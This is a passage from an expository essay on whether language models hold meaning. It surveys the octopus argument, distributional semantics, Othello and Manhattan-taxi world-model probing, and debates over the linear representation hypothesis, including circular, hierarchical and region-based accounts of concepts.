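Mathematicians usually let activations take any value, which makes the number of possible states infinite. Each description on the list can then be matched with a different state. A new set can be built by including each matched state that its description doesn't cover and leaving out each one that it does. This set disagrees with every description on at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out, and some properties therefore have no finite description. The argument is sound and comes from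 Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century.

Computers store activations with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states. If it has N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and in principle a person could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. But most of these properties have no short description. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 states and therefore about 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10²⁹⁵ texts of up to 200 characters, so fewer than one property in a trillion could have a description that short.

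But the calculation gives the same result for ten light switches as for ten neurons, so it is not evidence that the neurons encode alien concepts. Nearly all these properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no role in how the system works. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation, and they consider whether any such representation lies beyond human concepts an empirical question.

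The infinite version of the argument cannot apply to a real model. Any distinction a model acts on results from its weights and operations, which already form a finite description. The model therefore cannot be using a property that has no finite description. It could still use distinctions whose shortest description is far too long for anyone to take in, which brings the argument close to Wolfram's. Counting can't settle whether training produces many of these.

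Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the training text gives some reason to expect a large overlap between what models represent and human concepts. People wrote most of that text, and they mostly had human concepts in mind when they did. They also unknowingly leave patterns in their writing, and learning these patterns helps a model predict text. Many of them would be unfamiliar but not impossible to describe. One of the paper's invented examples is a representation that makes distant words likely to share a letter, which is peculiar but easy to state. Wolfram calls the territory between existing words "interconcept space" and describes it as places where people could have concepts but don't, at least yet.

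### Locating a representation before interpreting it

The most useful idea in *Xeno-Interpretability* is that researchers can find a representation without being able to say what it means. This idea does not depend on the counting. Biologists have described the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whale calls, but much of what the calls do remains unknown. Similarly, researchers could find a pattern of activation that recurs across many texts, change it, and measure a consistent effect on the output without having a name for the pattern.

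To count as a candidate xeno-representation, a pattern would have to pass those tests, and attempts to label it would have to give weak or unstable results. Changing any activation may disturb a model, so researchers should compare the effect of changing the pattern with the effect of random changes of the same size. They should also confirm the effect on new data, because a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some striking coincidences.

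The space of activations always contains a point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove about themselves. Pierucci and colleagues say that the existence of this point is not interesting by itself, but the point would become interesting if moving the activation towards it changed the model's writing consistently and repeatably. Their examples of what might be found are all hypothetical.

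Even a pattern that passed every test might have an ordinary meaning that nobody had guessed. Repeated failure to find a label would make that less likely but could not show that no human concept fits. The argument from Wolfram's tangled pictures has the same weakness, since it also relies on people having looked and not understood.

Nameless representations would also be only a limited problem for a general account, which has to state what kinds of structure a model uses and how they combine but does not need a word for every item. Pierucci and colleagues themselves propose looking for an operation that turns two representations into a third and still works on examples that were not used to find it. Such an operation would be a rule of combination even if nobody could say what any of the three representations meant. Missing names would be a bigger problem for Wolfram's semantic grammar,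 because a rule such as "objects can move" is useful only to people who know what counts as an object.

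## The view that models hold patterns of words and not meaning

A rule such as "objects can move" is about objects, but a language model learns mainly from text. Some linguists and philosophers hold that text can teach a model only how words go together. If they are right, the regularities that Wolfram noticed are not a grammar of meaning. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors gave this view its best-known slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots". The main argument for the view dates from 2020.

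### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. They define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn which *i* belongs to which *e*, however much text it gets, because its training data contains only the expressions.

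They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. These answers make sense only because A interprets them. The octopus has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a set of objects. When a bear later attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful reply.

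Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question about the bear, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases, perhaps because the web contains far more about bears and sticks than two castaways would ever write to each other. The story is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail. But good advice doesn't refute the claim about reference, because a model could give it without being able to recognise a bear.

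The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from something besides form, such as photographs paired with text, and many current models do learn this way. They argue that a model that has seen only Java code should not be able to work out what a program does when it runs, but they concede that public code includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. They add that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise such tests. Today's models routinely write unit tests, though nobody built a special detector for them into the models. Ordinary text also contains questions with their answers and instructions followed by reports of what happened, so form is hard to separate from everything else in practice.

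### Text around a word and the situation around a text

More recently, the philosopher Christoph Durt argued for a similar view in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. He distinguishes co-text, the text around a word, from context, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose and the life that people share. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm depending on context, but a language model has access only to co-text.

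Durt mainly argues against an example from the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning says that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something of what the word means. He concludes that models also learn meanings through connections between words. Durt answers that the definition helps only people who already understand "Indian" and "oboe". Someone who knew every relation between the characters in a Chinese book, but no Chinese, would learn very little from it. A child can learn "cat" from one example because cats are already part of the child's world.

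Durt nevertheless considers "parrot" too simple, because models recombine patterns that come from people using language in real situations. The surrounding text can therefore make up for a good deal of missing situational context, and experiments can test how much. Durt also argues that sensors and motors would make no fundamental difference, because the model would only receive more data that relates to other data. This argument is less convincing, since a brain also receives only nerve signals, which do not come labelled with what they represent.

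### The company a word keeps

Both sides rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts (co-texts, in Durt's sense) tend to have similar meanings. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. Another linguist, John Rupert Firth, expressed the idea in 1957 as: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" For example, anyone who reads that musicians blow into a shehnai and change its reed can tell that it is a wind instrument.

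According to Harris's hypothesis, the words that appear near a word are a clue to its meaning, but the hypothesis doesn't define meaning. Bender and Koller can accept it. They agree that models capture similarity between words, but they call this a weak reflection of meaning. The octopus may notice that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar messages without knowing what a coconut or a mango is.

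Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, go further and argue that meaning consists largely in a concept's role, or its relations to other concepts. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" depends less on reference than it seems to. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as one. Each would be a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this account, reference is one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks that part of "coconut", much as people lacked part of the concept of water before they discovered that it is H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal the other parts because people with concepts wrote it,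 just as the moon's motion can reveal gravity because gravity produced the motion.

One difficulty is that the same relations can fit more than one set of things. A list of distances between cities, for example, fits the world and its mirror image equally well, so something outside the list has to settle which one it describes. A small amount of outside information may be enough. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which models needed only a few examples connecting words to real colours or directions to match up the rest.

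*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's text might inherit reference in the same way. If so, reference would depend largely on the history of the words, and researchers could learn little about it by inspecting the model. By contrast, Piantadosi and Hill's view implies that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other, because neither its training data nor its design can show whether it has meanings.

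### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out which player holds each one takes some calculation.

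In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each move as a token such as E3, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

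Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which look for a direction, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the activations came from a network with random weights.

Li and colleagues showed that the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The result on these boards is particularly good evidence because they could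 not have appeared in training.

The linear probes failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The players alternate, so a direction that corresponds to black at one move corresponds to white at the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for probes for colour. Nanda and colleagues could then change the network's record of who owned a disc by adding a direction to the residual stream, which left 0.10 errors per position.

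These results refute the idea that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which. They don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about reference, because nothing connects the token E3 to a square on a physical board. They also don't show that the network learned Othello as a few short rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews later work that found many local rules in the network, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests shortcuts. An accurate representation of the board can evidently rest on many special cases, so an orderly representation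 need not have a compact grammar behind it.

### A map from place names

Othello is a small, closed system, and its network was not trained on sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of real places in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. The figure was 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for sites in New York City, many of them obscure. Probes for dates accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% in when news headlines appeared.

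The map might have come from the probe. If the model only recorded which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its labelled examples where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained the probe with one country left out at a time and tested it on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than the place itself. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot.

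Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model represents space, since it might instead combine features for regions that cross borders. As with the atlas, the relations between places came from text, but fitting them to human coordinates needed outside help. Nearby towns appear in the same texts, so under the distributional hypothesis we would expect something like this map. Mapping fixed locations is also less demanding than tracking a changing situation, as the Othello network did.

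### Bad routes from a good map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from the routes it produced looked little like Manhattan, and the model's performance collapsed when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had no coherent picture of the city.

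Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in that model's activations. They could identify 99.6% of its 4,516 intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection beside the destination, and the model finished the ride from there in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The streets were somewhat less clear. When the researchers inserted an intersection and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection became the most strongly activated for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

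The model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. The directions that represent different intersections inside the model overlap, and the signal for the current position weakens when the taxi has already gone far and still has far to go. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Vafa and colleagues built their map from journeys whose endpoints were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely.

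Another of the 2024 tests checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations showed the correct shared intersection. The failures reflected the difficulty of the whole ride, not confusion about where the two routes met.

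This shows that bad routes don't necessarily mean a bad map, at least for this model. The routes are still bad, and forced detours led to an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides. Good predictions can also be misleading evidence about a model's map. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2025 evidence from Vafa and colleagues that such models tend to group situations that allow the same next moves. The taxi model also represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar internal directions, though it keeps them distinct. A model that merged them completely could still choose a legal next turn every time without any record of where it was.

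### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose to replace the question of whether models understand with three more specific ones, about concepts, facts and principles.

Conceptual understanding requires one feature that brings together different descriptions of the same thing. Evidence for such a feature should show that it responds to all of those descriptions, responds most strongly only to that thing, and affects the model's output. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

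State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that match the facts, including facts that change. To demonstrate it, researchers need to show that the structure of the activations corresponds to the structure of the situation, and show by intervention that the model uses this correspondence. The Othello and taxi experiments do both. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes give evidence only of the correspondence.

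Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers a class of cases. Researchers should be able to isolate the mechanism, show that it works when they disable the rest of the network, and test it on new cases. The main example is the small network that does arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training set, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get new sums right. By then it was treating each number as a rotation around a circle and adding the rotations.

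A model that has such mechanisms may not rely on them for a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from recitation to general procedures. For example, researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism whatever its terms, but mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises is implausible, such as "all vegetations are institutions."

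In 2025 work that Beckmann and Queloz review, Merullo and colleagues identified weights that matter for only a few inputs. Removing them suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, while logical reasoning largely survived. This partly separates stored facts from general procedures, although the remaining weights do not necessarily encode rules of meaning.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

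Bender and Koller agree with Piantadosi and Hill that the octopus could not recognise a coconut. The two pairs disagree about whether an octopus that knew many other things about coconuts would know part of what "coconut" means. No experiment on a model can settle this, because they define meaning differently. A 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* found that about half of researchers in language processing thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, though some of the disagreement is probably about what "understand" means.

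Whether "understanding" should require conscious experience is also a decision about how to use the word, separate from the factual question of whether a model has such experience. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) distinguishes the structure of meaning from the conscious experience of it and argues that understanding needs only the structure.

A definition can also protect a claim from evidence. In 2020 Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without paired translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If that second interpretation is always available, it is hard to see what performance on text could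 count against their conclusion.

Two questions of fact matter for a semantic grammar: whether models have internal states that correspond to the situations a text describes, and how reliably models use those states. A rule for how a model combines its representations of an object and a movement would be just as useful if nobody called those representations meanings. The best evidence comes from models trained on Othello games or routes through Manhattan, where researchers can check the internal states against a complete list of squares or streets, but they have no such list for what ordinary sentences describe.

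## Whether a concept is a direction

If a language model represents a king, a Tuesday or a feeling, it must do so in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes. Researchers disagree about what shape to look for there. The leading proposal is that a concept is a direction in the space of activations, as "mine" and "yours" turned out to be in the Othello network. The shape matters for a general account because it limits how a model can combine concepts. A model can combine directions by adding them, but regions and curves would require other operations.

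### Arithmetic with words

The proposal grew out of work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that small neural networks learned for words in the years before large language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that these vectors allowed a kind of arithmetic. Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for sex (1 for male, −1 for female) and one for royalty. "King" would be (1, 1), "man" (1, 0) and "woman" (−1, 0). Then

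king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1)

which is where "queen" belongs. Put another way, the step from "man" to "woman" is (−2, 0), and the same step leads from "king" to "queen". Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and no single one of them has to stand for sex. The step only has to be roughly the same for every pair.

In practice the sum never exactly equals a word's vector, so the program picks the word whose vector is closest in direction. It measures this by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. How often this works depends heavily on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of one set of analogies but under 30% of a larger set called BATS, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby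 and colleagues, 2026).

The name "linear representation hypothesis" became common after 2022, when researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere stated the hypothesis as the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

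### An exact statement of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that people meant three different things when they said a concept is a direction. Some meant that pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ by the same vector, some that a linear probe can read the concept, and some that adding a vector to an activation can change the concept. They set out to show when the three are equivalent.

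"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the sex, and replacing it with the French "roi" changes only the language. The paper calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable because changing both also gives a word, "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed into French and Russian at once.

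The link to probing takes one line of algebra. Let λ be the model's final activation and γ the vector of a word. The word's score is λ · γ (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up), and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The odds of "queen" against "king" therefore depend only on a difference:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

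If γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all other such pairs, then the odds for every pair depend on λ along a single direction. This direction is also a probe, because its dot product with λ shows whether the model gives the female or the male word the higher probability.

For steering, Park and colleagues look at the difference between the activations for two contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Ideally, the two activations differ only in the concept. Adding this difference to another activation should then raise the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any separable concept, such as French versus English.

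### Why ordinary angles can mislead

Researchers often judge whether two concepts are independent by checking whether their directions form a right angle. Park and colleagues show that angles in the raw numbers may be meaningless. For example, the concept directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) among the word vectors form a right angle because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. If we double the first entry of every word vector and halve the first entry of every context activation, all the model's probabilities stay the same. A context activation of (3, 4) originally gives the first direction a score of 3 + 4 = 7. After the change, the activation is (1.5, 4), the direction is (2, 1), and the score is still 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 7. But the two concept directions are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), which form an angle of about 53 degrees. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor either version.

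Park and colleagues therefore propose a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, which they require to place all causally separable concepts at right angles. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. If somebody draws a word at random and says it is French, for instance, we learn next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

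⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) records how widely the word vectors spread in each direction. In effect, it measures each direction in units of that spread. If the words in the example were at first equally spread in both dimensions, the doubling also doubled their spread in one of them. Measuring in units of spread cancels this and restores the right angle.

With this measure, the direction found from word pairs and the direction needed for steering are the same vector. This is convenient because word pairs are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that differ in only one respect. Many measures meet the requirement, and Park and colleagues use the simplest, though they acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them.

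They tested this on the version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, using 27 concepts that included plurals, verb forms, capitals of countries and translations. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with one another far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Twenty-two of the concepts came from BATS, where GloVe had done badly, but this test was easier because the pairs only had to point in roughly the same direction, whereas an analogy fails whenever some other word lies closer to the sum.

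The direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs, also separated French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the direction from male to female did not. To test steering, Park and colleagues gave the model the opening "Long live the" and added more and more of the male-to-female direction, until "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. This change did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

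This is strong evidence for certain concepts at the last layer of the model. The theory covers only that layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing it for earlier ones. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. Relying on word pairs also limits which concepts can be studied. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no particular pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and that a given pair may differ in several concepts at once.

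### Kinds and sub-kinds

Unlike "male", the concept "animal" has no opposite. To cover concepts like "animal", *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives each one a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. The paper proves that the vectors for alternatives of the same rank, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. It also proves that each step down the hierarchy should be at right angles to the level above.

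In an invented example, "animal" is the vector (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1, 1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. A model could therefore change what kind of animal it is writing about without making it any more or less of an animal. The step from mammal to dog, (0, 0, 1), is at right angles to both the animal and mammal vectors. Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. They reported that the vectors fitted the theory.

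Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with random, nonsensical groups of words. These also came out at right angles and formed simplices. Joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, came out at right angles too. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles. In the 4,096 dimensions of the LLaMA-2 model above, they are typically within about one degree of a right angle. Simplices are also easy to get, since any three points that do not lie on a line form a triangle.

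Park and colleagues answered with a control in which they replaced "animal" with a random vector, and the right angle disappeared. Lee and colleagues think this contrast is largely trivial too, because a step away from an unrelated vector must point partly in the opposite direction to that vector.

The critics seem right that the angles by themselves show little, but the order from general to specific may still appear in another form. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examines the directions along which the vectors for related words vary most. The main direction separates the broadest branches of the WordNet tree, and later ones separate finer and finer branches. This pattern appears in old word vectors and in large language models, and it does not require exact right angles. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared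 Geometry* (2026) mentions another possible source of the simplices. Networks trained to sort inputs into classes tend to place the classes at the corners of a simplex, and predicting the next token is a kind of sorting.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models place the days of the week on a circle, and the months on another. The days repeat in a cycle, so a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped similar items in its dictionary, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes, without looking for circles in advance.

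A circle needs two dimensions. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, each following day is about 51 degrees further round. Tuesday then has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday (0.62, −0.78), so only the second coordinate distinguishes them.

The arithmetic that led from "king" to "queen" also fails here. The step from Monday, (1, 0), to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and still closer to Thursday than to any other day, including Friday. A rotation takes every day to the next, and rotation is the operation that the small network for clock arithmetic had learned.

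Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle when they calculate with days, for example to work out which day comes four days after Friday. When they moved the activation to other positions on the circle, the answers changed as predicted. This rules out the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. Engels and colleagues reject its claim that every representation is one-dimensional, but not its other claim, that an activation is a sum of a few representations. The circle may be one of the representations in this sum and take up a plane instead of a line.

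Other cases that Lee and colleagues collect are harder to reconcile with the idea that a concept is a direction. Several models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add two-digit numbers, and one arranges the chemical elements in a spiral like that of the periodic table. Recurrent networks, an older type, can record a token's position by distance from the centre, so that the same direction stands for different things at different distances. In two other models, a linear formula maps a country to its capital, but none maps a company to its chief executive, although models can output both kinds of fact.

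Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley proposed a general theory of such shapes in 2025. Pierucci and colleagues list it among the alternatives to single directions. In this theory, a feature such as the day or the year has many values, some closer to each other than others. The model represents these values as points on a curve or surface, called a manifold, and the distance between two values corresponds to the length of the shortest path between their points along the manifold. A single direction is the special case in which the curve is straight.

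The difference matters for steering. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle through a region with no days, and its midpoint is less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The route along the rim passes Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the two routes. Goodfire found seven clusters in a circle both in a model's activations and in its answers, so it fits a curve to the activations and steers along the curve.

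### Directions that lean towards each other

In Park's theory, the directions for independent concepts are at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that changing one concept would then not disturb the others. Kozlowski and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the most interesting information is in the angles that are not right angles.

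Kozlowski and Boutyline compared people's ratings of words with ratings computed from two Llama models. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each of 360 words on each scale, such as soft–hard. Kozlowski and Boutyline used 32 of these scales. In each model, they computed a vector for each word by averaging activations over four short prompts, such as a request to define the word. They built a direction for each scale from the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad" and "great" minus "terrible" for the scale from bad to good. They used a word's position along this direction as the model's rating.

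The model's ratings correlated with the human ones on every scale, from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Scales that people tend to rate alike had directions at small angles to each other. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that such ratings mostly reflect three underlying dimensions: how good, how strong and how active something is. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the model with 3 billion weights, and more than 33% in the one with 70 billion. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, three dimensions would account for about 9%. The three-dimensional space as a whole closely matched the one from the survey, but the only individual dimension that matched well was the one from good to bad.

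Kozlowski and Boutyline then asked each model whether it associated a word more with one end of a scale or the other, and changed the activations at that word while the model answered. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call a piano soft. The smaller the angle between two directions, the larger the side effect. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much weaker in the larger model, so it seems harder to steer in general.

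This may not contradict Park and colleagues, even though beauty and softness can vary separately (a diamond is beautiful and hard). Kozlowski and Boutyline measured ordinary angles in the middle layers, where the causal inner product has not been worked out. They also averaged over pairs of opposites without removing what beautiful things usually have in common. Their direction for beauty may therefore contain some softness because the two often go together, and a more carefully built direction might not. The experiment does show that a model's concepts, if found in the usual way, are not independent of one another.

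### Concepts as regions

A direction can rank things by how birdlike they are, but it has no boundary to separate birds from everything else. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) adds a boundary by giving each attribute, such as "can fly", a direction and a threshold. Everything beyond the threshold has the attribute, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold.

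Suppose the first coordinate of a space shows whether an animal flies and the second whether it hunts, with both thresholds at zero. A sparrow might be at (2, −1), an eagle at (2, 1) and a cat at (−1, 2). Flying hunters occupy the upper right quarter, where the regions of the two attributes overlap. Xiong calls this overlap the meet. The join of two concepts is the narrowest concept that covers both. For sparrow and eagle, this is the region of things that fly. Any set of concepts built like this forms a lattice, meaning that every two members have a meet and a join.

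This is closer to Wolfram's semantic grammar than a list of directions is, because it includes operations on meanings. Xiong proves that thresholds always produce a lattice, but the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, even a nonsensical one, so it is not evidence about language models. The evidence comes from two tests on WordNet. In the first, directions and thresholds recovered the attributes of animals in Gemma-7B with a score of 83 out of 100, compared with 45 for random directions. For events, the scores were 71 and 48. The second test used the attributes to predict which concepts fall under which others. For animals in a Llama model, it scored 77, compared with 67 for a simpler method based on averages. GPT-4o produced the list of attributes and labeled which objects have them, so the attribute scores partly measure agreement between two language models.

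The operations look less convincing. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" are "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The join of the two original words includes "equid" and "ungulate", which are right, but also "stallion".

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) define concepts as regions of the model's final activations. At the model's last step, each possible activation gives one word in the vocabulary the highest score. The activations for which "dog" scores highest form a cell with flat walls, and this cell is the concept "dog". "Pet" is a group of cells that includes those for dog, cat and bird.

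The cells follow a known geometric pattern, a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, as a map might assign each house to the nearest school. In a Laguerre diagram, each centre also has a weight that enlarges its cell. If a word has the vector *W* and the model adds no constant to its score, the centre is *W*/2 and the weight is |*W*|²/4. For an activation *z*,

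|z − W/2|² − |W|²/4 = |z|² − z · W

The term |*z*|² is the same for all words, so the word with the smallest value on the left has the highest score *z · W*. This holds for any model that scores words this way, whatever it has learned.

Ma and Wolfinger claim from their experiments that the weights help show which concepts include others. For "Dogs", a score based on weights and distances picked out both narrower words, such as "puppy", and broader ones, such as "Animals", while distance alone could not separate the two groups. On a larger test with the model Phi-2, the score was right for 73% of animals and 88% of plants, compared with 56% and 42% for Xiong's method. But this test compares how strongly "animal" includes "dog" with how strongly it includes an average word, and the weight of "animal" cancels out of the comparison. A word could therefore pass because it is related to "animal",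 even if it is not a kind of animal.

### One name for several claims

Part of the disagreement is about what people are claiming. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is several related claims. A feature may be a step between activations, a way of reading them, a term in a sum or a plane within the space. For each claim, they ask which changes to the numbers would leave it true.

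Transforming a model's representation space is like redrawing a map. Rotating a map preserves distances and angles, while changing its scale preserves only angles. Stretching it in one direction keeps straight roads straight and parallel roads parallel, but generally doesn't preserve right angles. The claim that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man" therefore remains true after stretching. So does the claim that the days of the week lie in a plane, which is why Yao and colleagues consider circles compatible with linearity. A claim that two concepts are at right angles may not hold after stretching, and a claim about how long a steering vector should be does not hold even after a change of scale.

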